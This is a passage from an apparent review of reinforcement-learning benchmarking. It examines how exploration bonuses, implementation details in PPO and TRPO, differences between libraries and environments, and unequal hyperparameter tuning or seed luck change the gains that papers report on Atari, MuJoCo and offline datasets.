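| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −35.9 | −1.8 | −15.7 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
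| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 14,856 | 17,287 | 18,773 | 42,993 |
| Beam Rider | 5,791 | 5,434 | 6,499 | 6,416 | 6,016 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 11,821 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 3,232 | 9,719 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, all the exploration bonuses beat ε-greedy, most by a wide margin. But RND does no better than the older pseudo-counts when both use the same agent and training time.

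The advantage does not extend to the other six hard games. Ali Taïga and colleagues judged the bonuses about equal to ε-greedy on five of them and clearly worse on Gravitar. One of the five is Private Eye, where the averages range from 5,277 to 26,364 but are very unstable. With PixelCNN, a neural density model for pseudo-counts, the average fell from 26,765 at 100 million frames to 12,211 at 200 million. Five seeds are too few to rank methods on a game with such unstable averages.

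On the easy games, pseudo-counts lowered the score everywhere except Seaquest, where they raised it by two-thirds. Across the full set of 60 games, RND had a higher average score than ε-greedy on 25, a lower one on 34, and the same score on one. Many of the differences were small, and two equally good methods could easily produce that split. Pseudo-counts with CTS won on 18 games and lost on 41, which is hard to attribute to chance. In Elevator Action, the pseudo-count agent scored 0 and ε-greedy about 76,000. The other bonuses also had large losses to ε-greedy. RND scored 2,675 in Chopper Command, compared with 12,578, and ICM scored 32 in Enduro, compared with 2,153. NoisyNets, which did worse than every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, beat ε-greedy on 44 games.

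The losses probably occur because a bonus changes what the agent is trained to maximise. If the game's own reward is plentiful, the agent gains little from the bonus and may give up points to seek novelty. NoisyNets avoids this because the agent trains only on the game's own reward.

To test whether tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had set the bonuses too high for other games, Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five easier games (Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout). The best bonus weight, β, for CTS fell to a fifth of its earlier value, and scores rose on the tuning games. Neither method improved on easy games outside that set, and both still did far better than ε-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge. For RND the search picked the same β as before, so the choice of tuning game doesn't explain its weak results elsewhere, at least within the range of values tried. Most of the gain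 on Montezuma's Revenge therefore seems to come from an interaction between the bonus and the game, and only a little from tuning.

### Objections to the test

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested only RND's bonus formula and left out several techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it. In the original, the stream of bonuses continues after the agent dies, so a risky jump into an unexplored room can still be worth taking. The network also estimates future bonuses and future game rewards separately, which allows a different discount factor for each. Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that such techniques were critical to RND's final performance, and add that they might help other bonuses too. Their study is therefore good evidence about the bonus but weak evidence about the whole RND agent. The full agent scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge, with 8,152 points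 against 5,199, but it also trained on almost ten times as many frames.

The difference in training time is a separate objection. When Ali Taïga and colleagues extended their runs to a billion frames, the extra training brought almost no benefit on the hard games, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. Scores on other hard games levelled off or even fell. However, a billion frames is still only about half of what RND originally had. The team had also chosen the settings for runs of 200 million frames, so they accept that tuning for longer runs would probably have helped.

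They raise a further objection themselves, which is that Rainbow may already do part of a bonus's job. It stores past experience and replays the most informative parts more often, so it can learn a lot from a rare reward without a bonus for going back to it. RND's original results fit this explanation. On Venture, PPO scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with RND, while Rainbow with plain ε-greedy scored 1,592. On Private Eye, RND raised PPO's score from 105 to 8,666, but Rainbow with ε-greedy averaged about 26,000. Apart from these two games and Montezuma's Revenge, RND's own paper tested three hard games and shows no clear gain over PPO on any of them.

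The label "hard exploration" depends partly on the agent. Bellemare's team gave these games that label because DQN with ε-greedy could not score well on them, but a stronger agent can score well on several. A lab that adds a new exploration bonus to a weak agent will see a larger gain than one that adds it to a strong agent, so neither gain reflects the bonus alone.

### Longer random moves in place of a bonus

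At DeepMind, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, tried to fix ε-greedy itself. Its weakness is that successive random actions tend to cancel out, so the agent jitters around its usual path and rarely gets far from it. In their version, the agent still decides at random when to explore, but it then repeats the chosen action for n steps, where n is also random:

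probability of n ∝ 1/n²

About 61% of these moves last a single step, as in ordinary ε-greedy, while roughly 6% last ten steps or more. The rare long moves take the agent to places it would otherwise almost never reach. The method doesn't estimate novelty or change the agent's reward.

The test used 57 Atari games and two agents, Rainbow trained for 200 million frames and the stronger R2D2 trained for 30 billion. Scores are human-normalised, and the human gap measures how far the agent falls short of human scores on average, so lower is better.

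| Agent and exploration | Mean | Median | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, ε-greedy | 9.16 | 2.26 | 0.143 |
| Rainbow, pseudo-counts | 6.67 | 1.73 | 0.150 |
| Rainbow, longer random moves | 9.34 | 2.30 | 0.130 |
| R2D2 alone | 39.55 | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| R2D2, RND | 42.17 | 11.14 | 0.151 |
| R2D2, longer random moves | 40.16 | 17.77 | 0.077 |

Of the three R2D2 agents, the one with RND has the highest mean score and the lowest median. A lab that reported only the mean could say that RND helps, even though it cuts the median by about a third. The R2D2 agents trained for about fifteen times as many frames as the original RND agent, so too little training doesn't convincingly explain the lower median.

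Dabney and colleagues found that the bonuses often beat their own method on the hard games, and that the bonuses' losses came from the rest of the suite. They had tuned the bonuses to explore about as well as in the published results, which may have favoured the hard games. They were also promoting their method, whose median with Rainbow is only slightly better than that of ordinary ε-greedy. The drop from adding a bonus is much larger than that difference, and it agrees with what Ali Taïga and colleagues found.

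Repeating a random action for several steps also works better in some environments than others. In most Atari games, pressing "right" does much the same thing everywhere, so repeating it takes the agent somewhere new. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do worse than ordinary ε-greedy in a maze that requires a turn every few steps, or in a grid full of mines that end the episode.

### A more favourable result for bonuses

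These Atari studies date from 2016 to 2020, and their agents are now old. A newer comparison, *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Castanyer and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), is more favorable to bonuses. It presents a shared code library with eight bonuses, including ICM, RND and pseudo-counts. It reports that, with PPO's settings held fixed, the bonuses led to strong performance on several sparse-reward tasks, including five hard Atari games.

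This conflicts with the earlier results less than it may seem to. The base agent is PPO, which RND had already helped on some of the same games. Yuan and colleagues also tested popular exploration tasks rather than the whole Atari suite, so they could not have seen the losses that bonuses cause on easy games. Their study supports using a bonus with PPO when rewards are sparse, but not adding one by default.

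The library also changes which bonus scores highest. On a set of 200 mazes from Procgen, earlier published scores were 3.0 for E3B (a bonus that measures novelty within the current episode), 2.5 for ICM and 1.7 for RND. With the library's versions, ICM scores 5.9, RND 5.0 and E3B 4.1. All three improve, but E3B falls from first to last. Much of the apparent difference between the ideas must have come from how earlier researchers coded and trained them.

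### Which suites favour which bonus

Fixed levels favour global exploration bonuses over episodic ones. A global bonus compares a state with everything the agent has seen in training, while an episodic bonus compares it only with what the agent has seen in the current episode. Pseudo-counts and RND, as used on Atari, are global. This suits Montezuma's Revenge, where the rooms never change and an agent that has searched a dead end has no reason to return. In a suite that generates a new level for each episode, a corridor that was a dead end in one episode may lead to the exit in the next. After enough training, a global bonus for that kind of corridor will have faded, but an episodic bonus resets each episode and so still rewards the agent for exploring it.

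Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu make this more precise in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023). A contextual MDP is an environment in which each episode has its own context, such as a particular generated level. They recommend a global bonus when the value of reaching a state with given features varies little between contexts, and an episodic bonus when it varies a lot. The amount of variation also depends on which features the bonus uses to judge novelty. If the bonus uses only the agent's coordinates, the same position could be valuable in one level and worthless in the next.

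According to the summary in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025), episodic bonuses tended to do better on MiniHack when levels had little in common, and global bonuses when levels shared more structure. RLeXplore has a similar result for Super Mario Bros. When each episode used a different level and agents trained on bonuses alone, the best single bonuses were E3B and RIDE, which both have an episodic part, and the best combination was the two together.

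Generated levels can also make a bonus less necessary. Yuan and colleagues compared a single fixed Procgen maze with the set of 200 generated mazes. In the fixed maze, an agent without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with bonuses did, especially when the network estimated the game's reward and the bonus separately. Across the 200 mazes, the agent without a bonus already reached the goal about half the time, and the bonuses added little. Some of the generated mazes put the goal near the start, so the agent finds its first rewards by chance and can learn from there. A lab that tested only on the fixed maze would report a much larger benefit from the bonus, even though the game is the same.

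Novelty can also distract an agent. If an agent is rewarded for failing to predict the next state, anything random will keep rewarding it. The standard example is a television showing static, which an agent could watch indefinitely because it never learns to predict the picture. Burda and colleagues saw something similar in Montezuma's Revenge when they replaced RND's prediction task with predicting features of the next screen and kept the rest of the method fixed. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Their emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in next, and the bonus never faded. RND avoids this problem because the current screen fully determines the output it has to predict. The problem might never have appeared in a version of the game without the random repeats.

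NetHack poses a different difficulty because it contains far more novelty than an agent can ever explore. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) used four NetHack tasks. One rewards the in-game score, and the other three give a reward only for reaching a certain staircase or a character deep in the dungeon. The paper left out novelty bonuses because Klissarov and colleagues had found in 2023 that RND, E3B and a third bonus, NovelD, did no better on these tasks than the plain reward. In the 2024 paper's own runs of two billion steps, an agent with the plain reward failed completely on the three sparse tasks, so a bonus that only matches it does not help there. Klissarov's team was introducing a rival method, so its finding calls for some caution, although one member, Henaff, had also co-invented E3B.

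Zheng and colleagues instead had a language model label the game's messages as helpful or unhelpful, and rewarded the agent for the helpful ones. Agents with this reward made progress on all three sparse-reward tasks. Finding a hidden passage and meeting a new kind of monster may be equally novel, but only a reward that uses some knowledge of the game can favour the passage. This advantage also depends on the suite, because the method needs text that describes what is happening, which NetHack provides.

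Even the format of the observations can change which exploration reward works best. Kayal and colleagues tested several on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and gave the agent either a compact code for each square or a colour image. With the compact code, a reward based on simple visit counts led to the best exploration. With images, the agent had to group similar pictures before it could count visits, and this reward performed much worse. A reward for varied choices of action was not always best, but its performance dropped much less because it does not depend on recognising states the agent has seen before.

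## How much of a reported gain comes from implementation details?

The ranking of three exploration bonuses changed when Yuan and colleagues reimplemented them. Few papers allow a check like this, because a new method and its code are usually published together. Researchers have checked the effect of implementation most thoroughly for PPO, a baseline in several of the comparisons above, and for its predecessor, TRPO.

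### How TRPO and PPO limit each update

John Schulman and colleagues proposed trust region policy optimization (TRPO) in 2015 and proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017. In each round of training, the agent plays with its current policy, and both algorithms then raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The advantage, A, measures how much better an action turned out. It is roughly the return that followed the action minus the return that a second network, the value network, predicted from that state.

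The experience comes from the old policy, so it is a poor guide to policies that behave very differently. Both methods therefore limit how far the policy can move in one round. They work with the ratio

ρ = (probability of the action under the new policy) / (its probability under the old policy)

TRPO maximises the average of ρA, but it only accepts policies whose KL divergence from the old one stays below a limit δ. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.) Enforcing this limit takes a lot of computation. PPO drops it and instead maximises the average of

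min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.50 and the advantage was +1. Raising the probability to 0.60 brings ρ to 1.2. Raising it further to 0.70 would bring ρ to 1.4, but the clipped value stays at 1.2, so the algorithm gains nothing by going further. With a negative advantage, it gains nothing by pushing the probability below 0.40.

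PPO scored higher than TRPO, and researchers widely credited the clipping.

### Nine additions in the code

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues looked for other explanations in OpenAI's public PPO code. They found nine additions that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all, and that the TRPO baselines lacked. Four control the scale of the data. The code divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, clips them to a fixed range, rescales observations to mean 0 and variance 1, and clips those as well. The other five are specially scaled initial network weights, tanh activation functions, a learning rate that falls during training, a cap on the size of each gradient, and PPO-style clipping for the value network.

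The team had enough computing power to test only four of the nine implementation details (reward scaling, initial weights, the falling learning rate and value clipping) in every combination. They trained PPO on two simulated robots with all 16 combinations, using five seeds and the best learning rate for each. The first three details made a large difference, and PPO needed them to reach its highest scores.

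None of the additions depends on PPO's clipping, so the team could add them to TRPO and remove them from PPO. They ran the four resulting versions on three Gym tasks. Each score in the table averages the results of at least 80 trained agents.

| Task | TRPO, plain | TRPO with additions | PPO, plain | PPO with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
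| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

An ordinary comparison would test PPO with its additions against plain TRPO and report gains of 501, 470 and 220 points. To divide each gain between the algorithm and the additions, one can change either one first. The two orders give different splits, so the next table averages them.

| Part of the gain | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions in the code | 408 | 397 | 288 |
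| Algorithm | 93 | 73 | −68 |
| Total | 501 | 470 | 220 |

By this calculation, the additions account for more than 80% of PPO's gain on Walker2d and Hopper. On Humanoid they account for more than all of it, because TRPO with additions beats PPO with additions. Engstrom and colleagues instead took the largest effect of each kind on each task, and reached the same conclusion. Switching algorithm changed the score by at most 242 points on Walker2d, 99 on Hopper and 224 on Humanoid, while switching the additions on or off changed it by up to 557, 421 and 444.

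"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" questions whether clipping in PPO limits the policy's movement in the way its formula suggests. At the start of each round the new and old policies are identical, so the ratio of their action probabilities is always 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. A large first step can carry the policy well past the limit, and in the paper's runs the largest ratios consistently exceeded it. The paper also tests PPO without clipping, using the best set of implementation details found in a search. On all three tasks, this version beat PPO that had clipping but not those details. It came close to PPO with both on Hopper and Humanoid, but scored 13% lower on Walker2d.

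These results come from three tasks in one suite, so they can't establish how much the additions matter on Atari. The tuning was also unequal, because the team searched for the best additions to TRPO and gave it an extra one, a limit δ that changes during training, while PPO kept its standard set. That search may partly explain TRPO's win on Humanoid. The study also doesn't show that the algorithms are equivalent. When both have additions, PPO still leads by 242 points on Walker2d, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. PPO is also simpler and needs less computation, which is a good reason to use it even when scores are equal.

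### Fifty choices in one program

A much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), found a bigger role for PPO's formula. The researchers built a single program in which more than 50 choices could be changed, and trained over 250,000 agents on five Gym tasks. Agents almost always learned nothing when every choice was set at random, so the researchers varied related choices together and left the rest near PPO's usual settings. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile score, which is about the best score a lab could expect from trying 20 random configurations.

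PPO's objective beat five alternatives on four of the tasks and was among the best on the fifth. TRPO was not one of the alternatives, so this doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues. The PPO and TRPO objectives could perform almost equally well even if both are better than less similar ones. Keeping the other implementation choices near PPO's usual settings may also have helped PPO, much as a home suite helps its method.

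Some choices that papers rarely mention had effects as large as a typical published gain. Initializing the last layer of the policy network with smaller weights raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. Rescaling the observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Value clipping, one of the nine additions in OpenAI's code, lowered performance at every setting tested.

The value of a detail can also depend on the task. Rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024), in *Open RL Benchmark*, found a similar split between suites. PPO usually calculates its value network's targets by mixing observed rewards with the network's own predictions, and they used observed returns alone instead. Scores fell on seven Atari games but stayed about the same on eight simpler control and MuJoCo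 tasks. With only three new runs per task, they could have missed a small effect on the control tasks.

### One algorithm, several codebases

Labs often use someone else's code for their baselines. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters. The table gives the average return over five runs, with its standard error.

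| Code for TRPO | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO's original code (2015) | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab (2016) | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines (2017) | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

OpenAI's PPO code scored 2,201 ± 323 on HalfCheetah. That is about 2,000 points more than TRPO from the same library but only 262 more than the original TRPO code, and with five runs the smaller gap could easily be chance. On Hopper, OpenAI's TRPO scored highest of the three TRPO implementations and slightly above PPO's 2,790, while rllab's scored less than half as much. Which library gives a weak baseline depends on the task, so a researcher could not have avoided the problem by learning which library is bad.

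DDPG varied just as much, with three versions scoring 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 on HalfCheetah. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because scores vary more between runs in deep reinforcement learning than in ordinary supervised learning, as *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates. Henderson and colleagues report about 1,255 for TRPO on HalfCheetah in another experiment. The gap between 205 and 1,939 is too large to be ordinary noise, but its true size could be quite different.

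### The same problem with recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, every method learns from the same recordings, which removes one source of variation, but implementation details still matter a great deal. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested 20 low-level choices on three methods: IQL, CQL and CRR (critic regularized regression), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to actions it estimates to be valuable. The scores are totals over nine D4RL locomotion datasets.

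| Method | Original | With better choices |
|---|---|---|
| CRR | 525.2 | 702.3 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 731.9 |
| IQL | 692.4 | no improvement found |

CRR went from far behind IQL, one of the leading methods at the time, to slightly ahead of it. The ten-point lead is weak evidence that CRR is better, since the team chose CRR's settings on these same datasets and used three seeds. Those choices are less likely to explain CRR's gain of 177 points.

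Two changes mattered most for CRR. One was adding layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a stable scale. The other was training two value networks and using the lower of their estimates, as several other methods already did. The second change may not count as an implementation detail, since a lab could have presented it as a new algorithm. Any estimate of the share of a gain due to implementation therefore depends partly on how a paper describes its method.

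IQL's official settings were already the best the team could find, but each of five changes, made on its own, lowered its score by more than 100 points. One of these changes, turning off reward rescaling, lowered the score by 17.2%. For CRR and CQL, turning rescaling on lowered the scores by 8% and 8.7%, respectively. Running all three methods with identical settings therefore puts either IQL or the other two at a disadvantage.

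The improved settings also transfer poorly to other datasets. On six AntMaze datasets, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze, the improved CRR scores a total of 41.9, compared with 384.0 for IQL. Omi and colleagues tested a larger collection of datasets and found that some of the advice from Kang and colleagues did not hold uniformly. For example, the importance of the learning rate varied widely between datasets.

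### Settings that belong to the environment

Two labs running exactly the same agent may not be running the same environment. Atari has the best-documented differences. By the time Machado, Bellemare and colleagues published *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), hundreds of papers had used the suite under many different protocols, and researchers often ignored the differences when they compared scores.

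Randomness is one of them. The Atari console had no source of random numbers, so the same button presses always lead to the same result, and a program can score well by memorising a sequence without looking at the screen. To show this, the team used the Brute, a program that searches for good sequences and replays the best one. Their remedy was sticky actions. At each frame, the game executes

the agent's new action with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action again with probability ς

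Without sticky actions (ς = 0), the Brute scored 6,909 on Asterix and DQN scored 3,501. With ς at 0.25, the Brute fell to 308 and DQN only to 3,123, so sticky actions reversed the ranking even though neither program had changed. Scores from before and after the introduction of sticky actions are therefore not comparable for methods that rely on memorised sequences, though they may still be roughly comparable for DQN, at least on the five games the team tested.

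Labs also measure training in different units. Most agents choose an action once every four frames, and that action is repeated in between. The traditional Atari limit of 200 million frames is therefore 50 million decisions. The later "100k" benchmark counts decisions, so it allows 400,000 frames. A reader who takes both numbers as frames will think an agent on the 100k benchmark learned from a quarter of the frames it actually used.

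Many Atari games give the player several lives, and labs disagree about whether losing one should end a training episode. If it does, the agent learns as though no reward could follow the loss, which may teach it to avoid dying. Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because the other rule uses game-specific information and can lower scores. Eight years later, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) showed that the choice could still have a large effect on DQN's scores. Among popular libraries, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL end the episode by default when a life is lost, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. Two labs can therefore both accurately report using default settings even though they trained their agents on different problems.

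### How one setting can double a score

A limit on the length of an episode caused an even plainer mismatch. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, trained PPO on 56 Atari games with five libraries, using the same hyperparameters in each. Their results for Atlantis, a game about defending a city, show how two labs' numbers can come apart:

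1. One lab runs PPO from OpenAI Baselines and another runs PPO from CleanRL. Their averages over five agents are 2,088,141 and 946,388 points, so the first lab appears to have a method more than twice as good.
2. CleanRL gets its games from Gymnasium, which stops every episode after 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. Baselines uses the older Gym library, which allows longer episodes.
3. An agent that is still alive after half an hour can go on scoring in one lab but not in the other.
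4. When the researchers gave Baselines the same limit, its average fell to 848,218. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

If the first lab had added a useless new idea to its code and copied CleanRL's score as the baseline, it could have reported that the idea doubled performance. Longer episodes don't always raise the score, so the direction of the error depends on the game. In Tennis, Baselines averaged −14.2 with the longer episodes and −3.9 with the limit, while CleanRL averaged −4.2.

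### Scores from different versions

Researchers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers because rerunning a baseline takes time and compute. Omi and colleagues point out that researchers in offline reinforcement learning have copied scores between papers that used different versions of an environment, such as v0 and v2, although the numbers were not directly comparable. The current Minari datasets follow the same recipe as D4RL's but are not exact copies, so datasets with the same name may contain different data. Simulators also change between releases. Andrychowicz and colleagues had to state which release of MuJoCo they used because the release can slightly alter how some of the robots behave.

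Sometimes nobody knows why a reproduced score differs from the published one. The published scores for CQL on the six AntMaze datasets add up to 303.6. Kang and colleagues followed the official code and settings, searched carefully for better hyperparameters, and got a total of 89.0. A paper could cite either total in good faith, and that choice would determine whether a new method with a total of 200 appears to beat CQL.

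### Have shared libraries helped?

Labs now rely much more on a few maintained libraries than they did when Henderson's team compared codebases. This may have reduced the differences between implementations, but the results from Hundal and colleagues are mixed. Half of all training runs beat the human score with PPO from Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines, compared with fewer than 15% with RLlib and Tianshou.

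Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example they had published. That makes the gap look less like a flaw in the algorithm's code, but it would mislead a lab just as badly, since most users follow the published example. RLlib's developers had not responded by the time the paper came out, and the researchers concede that they may have configured that library wrongly.

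The three better libraries were about equal across the whole suite. They differed significantly on nine individual games, and the limit on episode length explained three of those differences. With 56 games and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant differences, but some of the six unexplained ones are clearly real. On Chopper Command, Stable Baselines3 scored 5,519 and CleanRL 6,057, against 841 for Baselines. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL also differ from each other, even though CleanRL borrows its Atari settings from Stable Baselines3. Stable Baselines3 scored 1,521 on Gopher and 10,241 on Zaxxon, while CleanRL scored 4,946 and 5,548. After the researchers reported the differences, developers of the two libraries found two more inconsistencies in the code that might explain them.

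Such differences can change a paper's conclusions. The same team used the Stable Baselines3 version of DDPG to repeat three experiments from a 2017 study that had recommended settings for DDPG on HalfCheetah. The recommended batch size was still best, but the recommended network size and reward scale no longer did better than all the alternatives. The team describes these two outcomes as flipped, although in both cases the earlier clear winner was now tied for best.

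Taking every method from one shared library makes comparisons within a paper more consistent. It helps less with comparisons between papers, which may use different libraries or versions. Hundal and colleagues identified 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable. Archives of past runs can help if they record the exact software versions, as Huang and colleagues' archive does. Without such a record, someone who finds two different scores for PPO on the same game may have to rerun both programs to learn why.

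## How much of a reported gain comes from unequal tuning and lucky seeds?

Two labs can run the same code on the same version of a game and still report different scores because one of them tried more configurations. A lab normally publishes the score of its best configuration, and that score tends to be higher the more configurations it tries.

### The best of many tries

Suppose two methods are equally good, in the sense that randomly chosen hyperparameters give both of them the same normal distribution of scores. Let F(v) be the probability that a single trial scores at most v. The best of n independent trials scores at most v only if all n trials do, so

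P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

The mean of this distribution is the expected best score. For two trials, it is 1/√π (about 0.56) standard deviations above the mean of a single trial. Calculating it for more trials requires numerical integration.

| Trials (n) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.75 |

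If two methods perform equally well, a lab that gives its own method 50 trials and the baseline 5 should expect to win by about 1.1 standard deviations. If scores average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the lab will report roughly 72.5 against 61.6, a gain of 11 points.

Part of the winning score is also luck. A configuration's score in one run is its true quality plus whatever the seed happens to add or take away, and choosing the highest score favours lucky configurations as well as good ones. If both parts are normally distributed, the expected luck in the winning score is

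cₙ × s² / √(q² + s²)

where cₙ is the figure from the table, q is the standard deviation of true quality across configurations and s is the standard deviation across seeds. With q = 8 and s = 6, single runs have a standard deviation of 10. The best of 50 then lies about 22.5 points above the mean, but 8.1 of those points are luck and should vanish in a rerun. Averaging five seeds per configuration cuts the luck to 1.9 points.

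Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the extreme case, where every configuration is equally good but the best reported score still rises as a lab tries more of them. A common remedy is to pick a configuration and then remeasure it on fresh seeds. This removes the luck but not the advantage of a larger tuning budget. In the example, the lab with 50 single-seed trials keeps 14.4 points after remeasuring and the lab with 5 keeps 7.4, leaving a gap of 7 points.

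Real scores are rarely normally distributed. Many configurations fail completely, and many tasks have a maximum score, which limits how much extra trials can raise the score. The bias is still in the same direction, but its size has to be measured experimentally.

### Reporting a score for every budget

A lab that has searched at random can work out what a smaller search would probably have found, without training anything further. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, replace the unknown F with the shares observed in the lab's own trials:

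expected best of n = sum over observed scores v of v × [F̂(v)ⁿ − F̂(<v)ⁿ]

F̂(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and F̂(<v) is the share that scored less than v. The difference in brackets is the probability that v is the best of n draws. With four trials and a budget of two draws, the weights from the lowest score to the highest are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16.

In an invented example, a steady method scores 50, 55, 60 and 65 in four trials, and an erratic one scores 20, 40, 60 and 90.

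| Budget (trials) | Steady method | Erratic method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 60.6 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 79.2 |

The steady method wins with one trial, and the erratic method wins by 16 points with four. Giving both methods the same budget is fairer than giving them different ones, but which method is better still depends on the budget.

The same thing happens with real models. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a task that sorts film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets below about ten trials, and the neural network did for larger ones. They also revisited a finding by Peters and colleagues that ELMo, a pretrained model that supplies representations of words, works better with its weights fixed than with further training on the new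 task. In their experiments, this held for budgets between six hours and a day. With ten days, further training was better, and with less than two hours, it was better not to use ELMo at all.

The formula assumes randomly chosen trials, so it doesn't apply to a manual search, where each attempt depends on the last. Labs must also keep and publish their unsuccessful trials for it to be used. Dodge and colleagues drew up a checklist for reporting experiments, applied it to 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference, and found that none reported every item.

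### When every method gets 200 trials

Omi and colleagues tuned their ten offline methods with up to 200 trials per dataset, so they could compare a full search with a partial one. On 49 of the datasets, they also ran the original code for several methods, using the inventors' tuning advice where it existed and otherwise the settings for the most similar dataset. BCQ ranked above IQL in those runs, but after tuning, IQL ranked higher on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. The tuned versions also ran on different code, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

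The simplest methods also rose in the rankings. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, often came near the bottom in an earlier comparison by Tarasov and colleagues, who had standardised the code but had not tuned extensively for each dataset. In the tuned comparison it was closer to the middle. On the 28 MuJoCo datasets, seven of the ten methods, including behaviour cloning, had an IQM between 1.017 and 1.035. These scores are close partly because 1 is the score of the recorded behaviour and many of the recordings come from well-trained agents, which leaves little room for higher scores. Some differences between methods are much too large for tuning to explain. On the six AntMaze datasets, the methods stayed far apart even after tuning, with behaviour cloning at 0.22 and ACT at 0.88.

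A lab can also stop tuning too early without noticing. On the continuous-control datasets, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. A lab that stopped when its scores leveled off would therefore stop while the ranking was still changing. On Atari, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, but the best scores kept rising.

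Omi and colleagues then compared how much scores vary between hyperparameter configurations with how much they vary between seeds of a fixed configuration, across 731 combinations of method and dataset. Scores varied more between configurations in 92% of the combinations, or 83% with outlying configurations removed. Averaging ten seeds of one poorly chosen baseline configuration therefore usually controls only the smaller source of variation.

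The 92% figure is partly due to how widely they searched. Learning rates, for example, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, and some values in such a range are bound to be bad. Among the best quarter of configurations, hyperparameters and seeds caused about the same amount of variation, so seeds matter about as much as the remaining choice of settings when two methods are both well tuned. The 92% applies when nobody has checked that the baseline's settings are good.

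### Tuning and testing on the same seeds

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) compared the scores of tuned agents on the seeds used for tuning with their scores on new seeds. In one experiment they tuned 11 hyperparameters of PPO on Acrobot, a simple task in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip up to a given height. They compared several automatic tuning tools, including random search and DEHB, which tries many configurations in short runs and continues only with the promising ones. Each search had a budget equal to ten full training runs. In the scores below, lower is better.

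| Seeds used to judge each configuration | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

On the tuning seeds, DEHB scores better than random search in the first three rows. On new seeds it scores worse in every row, and in those first three rows its score is more than four times as bad as on the tuning seeds, a much bigger drop than the normal model predicts. Eimer and colleagues saw individual seeds collapse under settings that worked well with other seeds, so a configuration that happened to avoid a collapse during tuning could look excellent.

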